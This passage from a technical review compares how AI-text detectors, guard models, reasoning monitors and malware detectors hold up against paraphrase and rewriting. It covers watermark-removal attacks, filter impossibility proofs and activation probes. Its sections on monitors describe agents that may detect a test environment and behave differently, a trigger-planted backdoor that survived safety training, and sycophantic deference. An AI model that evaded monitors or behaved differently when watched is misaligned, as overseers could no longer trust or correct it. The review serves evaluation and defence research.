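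L = (1/n) · Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Here pᵢ is the guard's safety score for paraphrase i, and p̂ is the target. The method needs no human labels because the target comes from the guard's own scores.

Using the mean as the target reduced flips the most in some groups of replies, but it pushed scores towards "safe" and made the guards slightly less accurate. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose the target according to how the scores were spread. They used the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few scored much less safe, and the 40th if the scores were evenly spread.

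In the table, the flip rate is the average over replies that the guard rated confidently safe, ambiguous and confidently unsafe. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels.

| Guard | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
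| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

Accuracy improved for five of the six guards, so their verdicts didn't become more consistent simply because they stopped depending on the replies' content. After training, however, the smaller ShieldGemma had the lowest flip rate but was wrong about half the time.

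The fall in flip rates is harder to interpret, because the guard's own scores determine which group a reply belongs to. Pinneri and Louizos also tried temperature scaling, which makes scores more or less extreme without moving any across the 0.5 threshold. This can't change any verdicts, yet ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous replies fell from 50% to 3%, so replies must have moved between groups. Some of the improvement after training could have the same cause.

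Results were mixed on styles that the guards hadn't seen in training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Among replies that the guards had confidently rated unsafe, flips fell for all six guards. Among those confidently rated safe, flips fell for three guards and rose for the other three, from 18.9% to 26.9% in the case of the larger Granite Guardian. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains carry over to new styles, but for replies confidently rated safe, this was true of only half the guards.

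Training for consistency can also teach a detector a mistake if a paraphrase has changed the meaning. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B classified "Don't let anyone in" as unsafe and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as safe. After training, their scores were 0.12 and 0.44, both classified as unsafe, although the second sentence is ordinary security advice.

### Defences that didn't last

A defence may pass all its inventors' tests and still fail against an attack designed for it. Research on image classifiers has the longest record of this. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and a seventh in part. Those seven had made the classifier's mistakes harder for standard attack software to find, but had not removed them. The two defences they did not defeat both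 used adversarial training, which *How to Train your Antivirus* describes as the main defence to have remained effective over time.

Carlini later gave a talk on the field's record, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend. One example was a defence published at a top security conference. Its classifier was right on 92% of ordinary images and became more accurate under the inventors' own attack. Carlini changed one character of the code so that the attack pushed in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The highest accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images had also barely improved in the four years after 2020, despite more than 9,000 papers on the subject.

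Carlini expects language models to be harder to test than image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier has the clear goal of producing a wrong label, and software can work out which small change to each pixel makes that label more likely. Researchers have no agreed formula for whether an answer is harmful, and words can't change by tiny amounts. Text might still be easier to defend, because there are far fewer possible words than possible images, but Carlini worries that nobody could tell whether a defence had worked. Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving this one first.

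Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, likewise argue that progress has been slow even on toy problems and that the move to language models has made matters worse. Carlini co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for the talk. The malware experiments are more encouraging on one point, because Lucas and colleagues attacked each retrained detector directly and still found large gains in robustness.

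### What other fields can take from the malware results

Like the random rewrites in the malware experiments, the paraphrases that Pinneri and Louizos used were not chosen to fool the guard. Training on random rewrites gave MalConv almost no protection against a determined attacker, and training on paraphrases may protect guards just as little. Pinneri and Louizos say that their method addresses natural variation in language, not attacks, and suggest combining it with adversarial training. Less is known about monitors that read a model's reasoning, since nobody seems to have published a test that retrains one on reworded reasoning and then attacks it.

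The defender's shortcut from *How to Train your Antivirus* has no obvious use for essays or chatbot replies, because rewriting a text is already easy and checking that the new version means the same thing is harder. The shortcut might suit monitors that read records of an AI agent's actions, because a developer could edit the records without running the agent again. The developer would need a reliable list of edits that a misbehaving agent could actually cause.

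In AI-text detection, it is also often unclear how to label paraphrased text for training. If all the paraphrased texts in the training data were originally written by AI, the detector may learn to recognise paraphrasing itself and flag human writing that AI only polished.

Using several detectors with different training could help in any of these fields. Li and colleagues propose flagging a program if either of two detectors flags it, one trained on feature changes and the other on program changes, but they haven't tested this. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026) tested AI-written text in many styles and found that the styles that got past one type of detector were all caught by another with different training. Combining detectors this way would raise more false alarms, up to 2% of harmless items if each detector had a false-positive rate of 1%. An opponent who knew about both detectors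 could look for rewrites that fool both, which is probably harder than fooling one but may be possible.

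## Can a detector undo the rewriting or use evidence it leaves unchanged?

A detector can fully undo a rewrite only if the changes stand out from ordinary text or code. A cleaning program can remove hidden characters, but it can't identify which ordinary words replaced others. A trained model can partly reconstruct the original text from a paraphrase. Other evidence, such as a stored copy, a program's behaviour or a watermark, often survives a single rewrite. This evidence can still fail after repeated paraphrasing, or when software behaves differently under observation.

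### Cleaning up the input

The zero-width characters that made some detectors flag most human texts are easy to remove. Shill and Nandi tested a cleaning program that deletes them. It also replaces look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic letter used in place of a Latin "a", using a table of 47 pairs, and converts variant forms of a character to a standard one. Among human texts with zero-width characters, cleaning reduced the share that the log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged as AI-written from 98.5% to 1.0%.

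The table shows how closely the altered texts matched the originals, measured by shared three-character sequences, where 1 means identical.

| Alteration | Similarity before cleaning | Similarity after cleaning | Texts restored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 0.000 | 0.999 | 97% |
| Look-alike letters | 0.118 | 0.988 | 31% |
| Synonyms | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0% |
| DIPPER paraphrase | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0% |

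Few texts with look-alike letters were restored exactly, mainly because the table lacked one version of the capital I. Detection still returned to between 86% and 104% of its original level.

Cleaning works perfectly when an original and its altered version have the same cleaned form:

N(T(x)) = N(x)

Here x is the original text, T is the alteration and N is the cleaning program. Deleting zero-width characters satisfies the equation because English prose doesn't need them. But a synonym is an ordinary word, so if an essay contains "large", nothing shows whether the writer chose it or a program substituted it for "big". The cleaning program could satisfy the equation by changing every "large" to "big", but that would remove word choices the detector uses to distinguish people from machines.

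Cleaning too much can also harm innocent writers. Shill and Nandi tried a much larger table of look-alike characters, with 1,861 entries, which removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the small table. But it also changed 15% of unaltered documents, compared with 3%, and unlike the small table, it increased false accusations for four of the nine detectors.

Malware analysts also have to choose what to remove. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) describes a detector that replaces memory addresses with a placeholder, because they can vary without affecting what a program does. It keeps numerical constants, which may identify a particular encryption routine. It also discards functions that closely resemble code from common software libraries. On a test set, this filter discarded 0.5% of the malicious functions at a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, and nearly 9% at a looser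 threshold of 0.80.

For an AI judge, the nearest equivalent to a cleaning program is an instruction to ignore tone and framing, like the stricter grading prompt that made GPT-4o-mini's judgments much steadier. An instruction is less dependable because the framing remains in the model's input and may still affect its judgment.

### Reversing a paraphrase

*Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) trains a language model to turn paraphrases back into their originals. Training examples are easy to produce because a developer can paraphrase any collection of texts and keep both versions. The method relies on paraphrasing models changing text in consistent ways that another model can learn to reverse.

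In use, a classifier first decides whether a text is a paraphrase. If so, the inversion model writes 100 guesses at the original, and the system keeps the one whose style differs most from the paraphrase. An ordinary detector then scores that guess. The researchers counted paraphrased human texts as human, so the detector had to determine whether a human or an AI wrote the original.

Across seven detectors tested on Reddit comments, scientific text and film reviews, average AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.82. The paper reports this gain of about 12 percentage points as a 22% improvement, which is the average relative increase. Binoculars improved from 0.77 to 0.89 on Reddit and from 0.92 to 0.98 on scientific text. A version without the separate classifier judged whether a text was a paraphrase by how much the inversion model changed it. Its judgments were often wrong on scientific text, where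 it lowered Binoculars to 0.86.

The inversion model recovered machine-written originals better than human ones. On BLEU, which scores the overlap in word sequences from 0 to 1, a single guess averaged 0.34 for machine text and 0.13 for human text, compared with 0.17 and 0.08 for the paraphrases themselves. Human text is harder to recover because people use less predictable words. This weakness matters because a detection error on human text would mean a false accusation.

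Shill and Nandi say that their experiment had the opposite outcome, but both results can be correct because the experiments tested different operations. Shill and Nandi paraphrased each document five more times and scored the new versions, without training a model to recover the original. On 100 human and 100 machine texts, the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and from 0.96 to 0.77 when the machine texts were already paraphrases. Paraphrasing a text again adds the paraphraser's style, which an inversion model is trained to remove. Shill and Nandi also paraphrased every text, while Rivera Soto and colleagues changed only those that looked like paraphrases.

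Rivera Soto and colleagues found that their method also worked on kinds of text it hadn't trained on, and that the inversion model could partly reverse GPT-4's paraphrases, even though it hadn't trained on any. But they didn't test paraphrases chosen to defeat the inversion model. They also measured the benefit by AUROC, which can rise while the detection rate at 1% FPR falls, as happened with Binoculars after DIPPER paraphrased the text.

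The malware equivalent is unpacking. A packed program carries its code compressed or encrypted and restores it when it starts, so an analyst can often recover the original code exactly. Some protection tools instead translate the code into instructions for a private virtual machine. Karbab acknowledges that AsmRAG fails on these programs unless another tool first translates the code back.

Inversion seems less promising for monitors that read a model's reasoning. If neutral rewording removes the phrase "according to the insider", as it may have done in OwlSight's sycophancy test, an inversion model could only guess that the phrase had been there, and a guess would be poor evidence of misbehaviour.

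### Searching a store of known texts

A company that runs a language model could keep every text the model writes and compare suspicious texts with this store. Krishna and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a defence against their own paraphraser, DIPPER. If y′ is the suspicious text and y₁, y₂, … are the stored ones, its score is

score(y′) = maxᵢ similarity(y′, yᵢ)

The company flags the text if the score passes a threshold. The score measures only how closely the text matches a stored one, so the quality of the writing doesn't matter. At a 1% false-positive rate, with 15 million texts in each store, the search found 97.3% of paraphrases of text in the style of Project Gutenberg books and 80.4% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-style text. In a smaller test on answers by GPT2-XL, with DIPPER at its strongest setting, the search found 97.8% of the paraphrases, while DetectGPT found 7.6%.

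The best search method, BM25, compares words and gives rare ones more weight. In one test it found 95.2% of paraphrases, compared with 75.4% for a method that compares numerical summaries of meaning. The defence therefore depended partly on words that DIPPER left unchanged, and a paraphraser that replaced more of them would probably evade it more often. The search also worked poorly on short texts. It found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when it had only 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and improved as the text grew to about 50 tokens.

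Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, replied by paraphrasing the texts repeatedly with DIPPER. The search still found almost all the texts after one round, but fewer than about 60% after five. Repeated paraphrasing lost some of the meaning. Human raters judged that 70% of the paraphrases they rated across all five rounds preserved the content well, compared with 61% of those from the fifth round.

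Sadasivan and colleagues also showed how the store could incriminate an innocent writer. If someone asks a chatbot to paraphrase a student's essay, the company stores the paraphrase, and the student's original then matches it. The original matched in every case they tried. This could also happen without malice, for example if a student asked a chatbot to improve a draft, disliked the result and handed in the original.

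Storing ChatGPT's output would be cheap. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that it would take up about 5 terabytes a month, which fits on a portable hard disk, assuming 2 billion monthly visits with 500 tokens of output each. Searching a month's output would take about 130 seconds on a laptop, and less on a company's servers.

A larger store could make the search less accurate, though, because more texts would match by chance. As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for the book-style text and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia. A month of ChatGPT output in 2023 was more than 130 times the size of the 15-million-text store. If Wikipedia detection kept falling by about 10 points with each fifteenfold increase, it would be around 63% at that size. This is a crude projection from one dataset. Searching only a limited period, such as the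 weeks before an essay was due, would reduce the problem.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because even a search that answers only yes or no could reveal something about what other users had discussed with the model. Krishna and colleagues suggest admitting only trusted users, such as teachers, and limiting the number of queries. These restrictions would also stop a writer from testing draft after draft. Sadasivan and colleagues object to storing the conversations at all. The search also has gaps, since one company cannot search another's store, and text from an open model run privately would not be in any company's store.

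### Searching a store of known malware

AsmRAG applies the same idea to programs. It divides a program into functions and uses a language model to convert each into a list of numbers meant to reflect what the code does. It then finds the functions most similar to each one in a database of malicious and harmless code. AsmRAG flags a function if enough of its close matches are malicious, and flags the program if it has flagged more than 15% of the functions.

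Karbab tested it on the published source code of five malware families, compiling each into 30 files with different compilers and levels of optimisation, which makes code faster or smaller. Karbab excluded every file compiled with the setting under test from the database and the training data. The table shows F1 scores out of 100. EMBER is the decision-tree classifier that Song and colleagues attacked, and ResNeXt+ treats a program as an image.

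| Compiler optimisation | EMBER | ResNeXt+ | AsmRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 92.0 | 96.8 |
| Moderate | 82.1 | 83.0 | 95.1 |
| Aggressive | 76.4 | 79.2 | 94.0 |

Recompiling is incidental rewriting, because nobody chose the settings to fool AsmRAG. The database also contained the same programs compiled in other ways, so the test shows that AsmRAG can recognise known malware in a new form. Karbab argues that AsmRAG also resists padding with harmless code, but the compilation test didn't measure this. The verdict depends on the share of functions flagged, and padding lowers that share unless the library filter removes the added code.

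A malware database avoids the privacy problem because it contains malicious programs and ordinary software, not customers' conversations. It also helps detect programs that aren't in it, as long as they share functions with known malware. AsmRAG does poorly on entirely new code and needs far more computing power than EMBER, so Karbab recommends it as a second check on files that a faster detector has flagged. A developer could compare an AI agent's actions with records of past misbehaviour, but new kinds of misbehaviour would also be hard to detect this way.

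### Watching what a program or agent does

Antivirus companies also run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records each program's behaviour. Rewriting that preserves behaviour leaves this evidence in place, unless the program behaves differently in a sandbox.

Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, describe how malware exploits this exception. Some programs look for signs of a sandbox and crash, wait or act harmlessly if they find any. Others contain a logic bomb, which stays inactive until a trigger such as a certain date. If an analyst runs a test suite only in the sandbox, either kind of program can pass every test and still do damage on a victim's computer.

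AI agents can pose the same problem. Checking their actions as well as their reasoning should make a monitor less dependent on wording, and the judge that could see coding agents' actions kept flagging all eight reworded runs. But an agent may be able to tell from its instructions, files or tools that it is in a test. Aonzo and colleagues cite an experiment that trained a language model to misbehave only when its prompt contained a trigger, such as a different year, and ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

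The comparison with malware has limits. Malware authors intend harm, whereas developers usually build agents to do useful work, and the researchers in that experiment added the hidden behaviour on purpose. Aonzo and colleagues offer an argument but don't measure how often agents behave differently in tests. Their advice still seems sound. Developers should run the same task in several versions of the test environment and report the worst result. They could also connect an agent to realistic tools but block any action that can't be reversed. If an agent repeatedly checks what kind of environment it is in, that is a warning sign.

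AI-text detection has no direct equivalent to observing what a program does when it runs, because text can't be run. The closest equivalent is evidence of how the text was written, such as saved drafts, which would show part of the production history that Schnell calls Z.

### How well watermarks survive paraphrase

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model adds as it writes. In the best-known method, KGW, the previous token determines a random division of the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the model favours green tokens. Someone with the secret key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If a text has n tokens, of which g are green, and ordinary writing would contain a share γ of green tokens, the score is

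z = (g − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

With γ = 0.5, ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens. A watermarked text with 130 scores 4.2, above the threshold of about 2.3 for a 1% false-positive rate. Paraphrasing replaces some tokens with others that are green only by chance, and also changes the previous tokens that determine the green lists. If the count fell to 112, the score would be 1.7 and the detector would miss the text. A 400-token text with the same 56% share of green tokens would score 2.4 and be flagged, so watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts.

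In 2023, watermarks withstood paraphrase better than the other detectors that Krishna and colleagues attacked. One pass of DIPPER at its strongest setting reduced the detection rate for watermarked GPT2-XL text from 100% to 57.2%, while DetectGPT's rate fell to 4.6%. Sadasivan and colleagues tested watermarked text from a different set, where one round of paraphrasing lowered detection from 99.8% to 80.7% and five rounds lowered it to below 20%. They also queried a watermarked model a million times and estimated enough of its green lists to help a person write text that passed as watermarked.

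*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark for models that send each token through a few of their many specialised subnetworks. After a different language model paraphrased the watermarked texts, the detector caught 34.9% of the texts from one model and 57.0% from a second. It flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts without the watermark, whereas Binoculars flagged 14% of human texts paraphrased by DIPPER. A paraphraser can easily make human writing look machine-written, but is unlikely to produce the watermark's secret pattern by accident.

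*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reported much worse results. Paraphrasing removed all the detected watermarks from KGW and a related method, Unigram, and 58 of 59 from Google's SynthID. But the tested version of SynthID had detected only 20% of the texts before paraphrasing, so the result may not apply to Google's own system. The paper cites 2025 results in which SynthID detected 49.8% of texts after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation.

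Newer watermarks rely on features of the text or model that paraphrasing changes less. *PASA* (2026) bases its watermark on the text's meaning instead of its exact tokens. This watermark withstood DIPPER better than word-level watermarks did, especially when the paraphraser changed the word order. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) adds a signature by altering the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. The signature also withstood DIPPER better than KGW did. Detection accuracy fell slightly when the researchers paraphrased the human texts too, because some of them then appeared to carry the signature.

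Watermarks are of little use against malware, since malware writers have no reason to add them. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) added watermarks by having a model reword existing text, and found this less effective for code because the program still had to work. Watermarks also don't help a company monitor its own AI system, because the company already knows which model produced the output and needs to know whether the output is harmful.

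### Reading a model's activations

A company that runs its own model can also inspect the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reasoning. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a property from these numbers, such as whether a hint influenced the model's answer. Rewording the reasoning afterwards doesn't change the recorded activations, but they may change if the model learns to write its reasoning differently.

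In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared three kinds of probe and a simple classifier that uses only word frequencies (TF-IDF) with GPT-5.2 monitors that read the written reasoning. On data unlike the training examples, the probes and the classifier all beat the monitors on average across seven main tasks, though no method was best on every task.

The gap between the probes and GPT-5.2 was largest on the task of predicting whether a model was about to stop reasoning. All the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on unfamiliar data, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance. It predicted that the reasoning would end in at least 93% of cases, but it ended in only half.

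In another task, the prompt gave a Stanford professor's opinion, and the methods had to detect whether the model had deferred to it. The table shows G-mean², on which random guessing scores 0.25.

| Method | Familiar kinds of question | Physical reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.65 | 0.40 |

GPT-5.2 did best of the three on familiar questions, but the attention probe, which combines activations from the whole reasoning, did best on new ones. Probes can also fail on new data. In a sycophancy test, a linear probe scored 0.81 on moral dilemmas and GPT-5.2 with examples scored 0.83, but both fell to about chance when the task changed to judging sarcasm. The model's uncertainty about its answer was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm task, so a method could succeed there by detecting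 hesitation instead of sycophancy.

Ivanova and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which a GPT-5.2 monitor did poorly on unfamiliar data. This favours the other methods, so the averages don't show that probes are better monitors in general. The probes also had many labelled examples of each task, while GPT-5.2 had a description and at most a handful of examples. A developer looking for a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen before wouldn't have those labelled examples.

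The experiment also didn't reword any reasoning. The word-count classifier did well, but it depends entirely on word choice, so it could be among the easiest detectors to mislead by paraphrase. Probes might hold up better, but someone would have to test them on models that express the same reasoning in different words.

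## What can be proved about detectors and rewriting?

Researchers have proved that no malware detector can be right about every program, and that no AI-text detector can work well if human and machine writing are too similar. They have also proved limits on watermarks and on filters for AI systems. Most of these results show that errors must exist but not how common they are, so they help little in judging a particular detector. Some malware detectors come with a certificate, which is a proof that a verdict cannot change while edits stay below a stated size. That size is usually much smaller than the changes real rewriting makes.

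### Why no program can detect every virus

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, showed that complete defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of computer systems, partly because no detector can identify every virus without error. The proof, which *Cure of Computer Viruses* sets out briefly, assumes that a perfect detector D exists and describes a program that runs D on itself and then acts contrary to D's verdict. If D classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D classifies it as not a virus, it infects other programs. D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector can't exist.

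The proof rules out only a detector that always gives an answer and never makes a mistake. A detector can still catch every virus by flagging everything, or avoid mistakes by answering "unsure" when it can't tell.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the limit from viruses to behaviour of any kind. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it does.

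Rice's theorem implies that any detector that always returns a verdict, and that flags some programs and passes others, must give different verdicts on some pair of programs that do exactly the same thing. Suppose instead that no meaning-preserving rewrite ever changed the detector's verdict. The verdict would then depend only on the program's behaviour, and by Rice's theorem the detector would have to give every program the same verdict.

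So no useful malware detector can resist every rewrite, but the theorem doesn't show how hard such a pair is to find. It also assumes a computer with unlimited memory and programs that may run forever. A real detector can run a program for a minute to see what it does in that time, although the program may do something else later.

### How alike human and machine text can be

These theorems don't apply to AI-text detection, because an essay isn't a program that runs. Detecting AI text is difficult because a person and a machine might write the same text. Sadasivan and colleagues measure this overlap by total variation distance (TV), the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in the set. TV is 0 if people and the machine produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. If 60% of machine essays contain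 a certain phrase and 10% of human essays do, TV is at least 0.5.

At a given threshold, a detector flags a certain set of texts. Its detection rate d and false-positive rate f are the probabilities that a machine text and a human text, respectively, fall in that set. These can't differ by more than TV, so

d ≤ f + TV

AUROC equals the area under the curve of d plotted against f. The curve lies inside a square with sides of length 1, and the inequality cuts a triangle off the top left corner. Two sides of this triangle have length 1 − TV, so the remaining area gives the bound

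AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.875. If TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.595, which is little better than guessing. At a 1% false-positive rate, the same inequality limits the detection rate to 51% when TV is 0.5 and 11% when TV is 0.1. Catching 90% of machine texts at the same false-positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The bound covers every possible detector, but it is hard to apply because there are too many possible texts to measure TV directly. A detector's measured performance does set a minimum for TV. Binoculars' detection rate of 74% at 1% FPR means that TV was at least about 0.73 for the unaltered texts, while its 30% after synonym substitution shows only that TV was at least 0.29 for the altered ones. The altered texts may have become that similar to human writing, or Binoculars may have missed differences that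 another detector could use. A fall in one detector's performance therefore doesn't show that detection has become impossible.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to fall as language models improve. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared text from four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text. The larger models had lower TV. This is weak evidence about current chatbots, because the grouping discards most of what distinguishes one text from another. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 to continue web pages, whereas chatbots often have a recognisable style. Binoculars detected ChatGPT's text far better than text by the older model MPT. Better models therefore aren't necessarily harder to detect, though someone could train one specifically to imitate human writing.

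The bound also applies to particular groups of writers. Suppose a paraphrasing model writes so much like a certain group of people that the TV between its text and theirs is 0.1. A detector that catches 60% of the model's paraphrases must also flag at least 50% of that group's writing. No detector can avoid this trade-off unless it has evidence besides the text.

### Longer and repeated samples

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector can examine many samples from the same source. If human and machine text differ at all, the total variation distance between collections of each approaches 1 as the collections grow.

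Suppose 50% of human sentences and 60% of machine sentences have a certain property. A detector can learn little about the author from one sentence. But among 369 independent sentences, about 185 would have the property if a person wrote them and about 221 if a machine did. A gap that large would seldom arise by chance, so a detector could usually tell which wrote them by counting the sentences with the property.

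The number 369 comes from the formula in their proof. If δ is the TV for one sample, the number of independent samples needed for an AUROC of ε is

n ≥ (1/δ²) · log(2/(1 − ε))

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.95, the formula gives an n of about 369 sentences, though roughly 135 would be enough in the counting example. Halving δ quadruples n, so a rewriter who makes each sentence slightly more human-like can greatly increase how much text the detector needs.

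In one set of experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it examined two passages from the same source instead of one. A paraphrasing model lowered the performance of one of OpenAI's detectors by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer texts than on shorter ones.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that independent samples are often unavailable. Sentences in one essay share a subject and an author, so each new sentence adds less information than an independent one would. Chakraborty and colleagues give a second formula for dependent samples, under which detection requires more samples. A teacher also can't ask a student to write many essays for one assignment, and a person may edit some of the posts on an automated social media account.

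The two results are compatible because TV can be low for a single sentence and high for a thousand posts. Detection is therefore more promising for an account with a long history than for one short essay. Additional samples help only if they all come from the same kind of source, but a student may write some paragraphs and generate others.

### Watermarks that survive every rewrite

A watermark increases TV on purpose by giving machine text a pattern that human text lacks. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked whether such a pattern could survive any rewriting. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to withstand a specified set of changes, such as replacing a limited number of words.

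"Watermarks in the Sand" proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge how well a text answers the original prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that can lead, within a reasonable number of steps, to almost any other good answer. The attacker doesn't need to have the secret key or even know which watermark the text has.

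The argument relies on watermarked texts being a small share of all good answers to a prompt. If they were a large share, the detector would often flag good answers that people wrote. So an attacker who can reach a roughly random good answer will almost certainly get one without a watermark.

The new text must match the original's quality but can differ in meaning. For an essay assignment, a different essay that would get the same grade is enough. The theorem therefore doesn't show that meaning-preserving rewrites can remove every watermark. It is more relevant to a student who needs any good essay than to someone who needs to publish a particular argument.

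Zhang and colleagues also tested three watermarks on text from a small language model, Llama 2 7B. For KGW, the average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the usual threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the originals and preferred the originals only slightly more often.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions and found that neither held well in practice. To test whether the changes could lead to almost any good answer, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one step by step, and asked a language model which original the altered text came from. If the changes had led to a random good answer, the model could only have guessed. Llama 3.1 70B was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the rest.

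This shows that the texts kept some trace of their origin, but not necessarily the watermark. The removal rates are better evidence of whether the watermark survived. Attacks on three watermarks succeeded 26% of the time on average, but only about 10% after people rejected the lower-quality texts. Harel-Canada and colleagues also compared automatic judgments of quality with human ones, and the best automatic judge had an F1 score of only 77%. The earlier results, which relied on GPT-4 to judge quality, may therefore have been too favourable to the attacker.

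None of this refutes the theorem, which covers only attackers who satisfy its assumptions. Zhang and colleagues expect those assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, and the models in the 2025 test are no longer among the best. Other kinds of rewriting can work better, as repeated paraphrasing did in Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments.

### Filters around AI systems

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved limits on filters that block harmful prompts or outputs. These filters can query the AI model during their own training but can't inspect its internal workings.

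They showed that some models can't be protected by any prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model. The proof assumes that some cryptographic puzzles can't be solved without a certain amount of computing time. The model can then have enough time to respond to something in a prompt that a faster filter can't detect. Two other versions of the result apply even to filters much slower than the model, but they require the model to share a secret with the malicious user or have a public encryption key.

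The result for outputs covers filters that use more computing power than the model. For any model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. The definition of harm is constructed as part of the proof, and the filter has no direct access to it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with outputs whose harm is hard to assess, such as a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain kinds of customer.

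They also studied filters that reword prompts before passing them on. If a watermark can withstand certain edits, some model will respond to harmful prompts that withstand the same edits. The more robust watermarks turn out to be, the less a defender can rely on rewording to remove hidden instructions.

Ball and colleagues prove that models exist for which external filters fail. This doesn't establish their broader conclusion that external filters can't make AI systems safe. They call the behaviour of the model in their main proof contrived, and an ordinary model may never behave that way. But the proofs are a good reason not to rely on a filter alone when nobody has grounds to trust the model it is used with.

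### Which limits apply to AI monitors

The AUROC bound and the watermark theorem are about detecting a text's origin, so they don't limit a monitor that judges meaning. If a text's content determines whether it is harmful, no text belongs to both classes. The total variation distance between harmful and harmless texts is then 1, and the bound allows an AUROC of 1. A monitor may still make mistakes for other reasons.

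When a monitor reads a model's reasoning to infer what caused its answer, however, the text may not contain enough information to tell. If the model writes nearly the same reasoning whether or not a hint influenced its answer, the TV between the two cases is low, and the AUROC bound applies to the monitor just as it does to an AI-text detector. With a TV of 0.1, the monitor could catch at most 11% of the influenced answers at a 1% false-positive rate.

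Rice's theorem applies to a monitor that has to predict what an AI agent's code will do by reading it. It doesn't prevent a monitor from recognising a harmful act in a complete record of what the agent has already done. The theorems by Ball and colleagues concern whether content is harmful rather than where it came from, so they apply to monitors that see only prompts and outputs, but not to a developer who inspects the model's activations.

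### How a certificate works

A certificate offers a guarantee about one input at a time. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, developed certificates for detectors that read sequences, and tested them on MalConv. Their method, also called RS-Del, has four steps:

1. Delete each byte of the file at random with probability p, for example 0.995, and keep the rest in order.
2. Have MalConv classify what remains.
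3. Repeat this many times, about a thousand or more, and take the majority verdict.
4. Calculate from the size of the majority how many bytes someone could change without altering the verdict.

The last step works because the deletions usually remove an attacker's changes too. If the attacker replaces r bytes, a random deletion removes all of them with probability pʳ. The original and altered files are then identical after the deletion, so MalConv classifies them the same way.

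Let μ be the share of remainders of the original file that MalConv classifies as malicious. In the worst case, every remainder that still contains a changed byte counts against that verdict. These make up a share 1 − pʳ of the total, so the share of malicious verdicts for the altered file is at least

μ − (1 − pʳ) = μ − 1 + pʳ

The overall verdict stays the same as long as this share is at least the threshold ν. Solving for r gives the certified radius, the largest number of changes the guarantee covers:

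r = log(1 + ν − μ) / log p, rounded down

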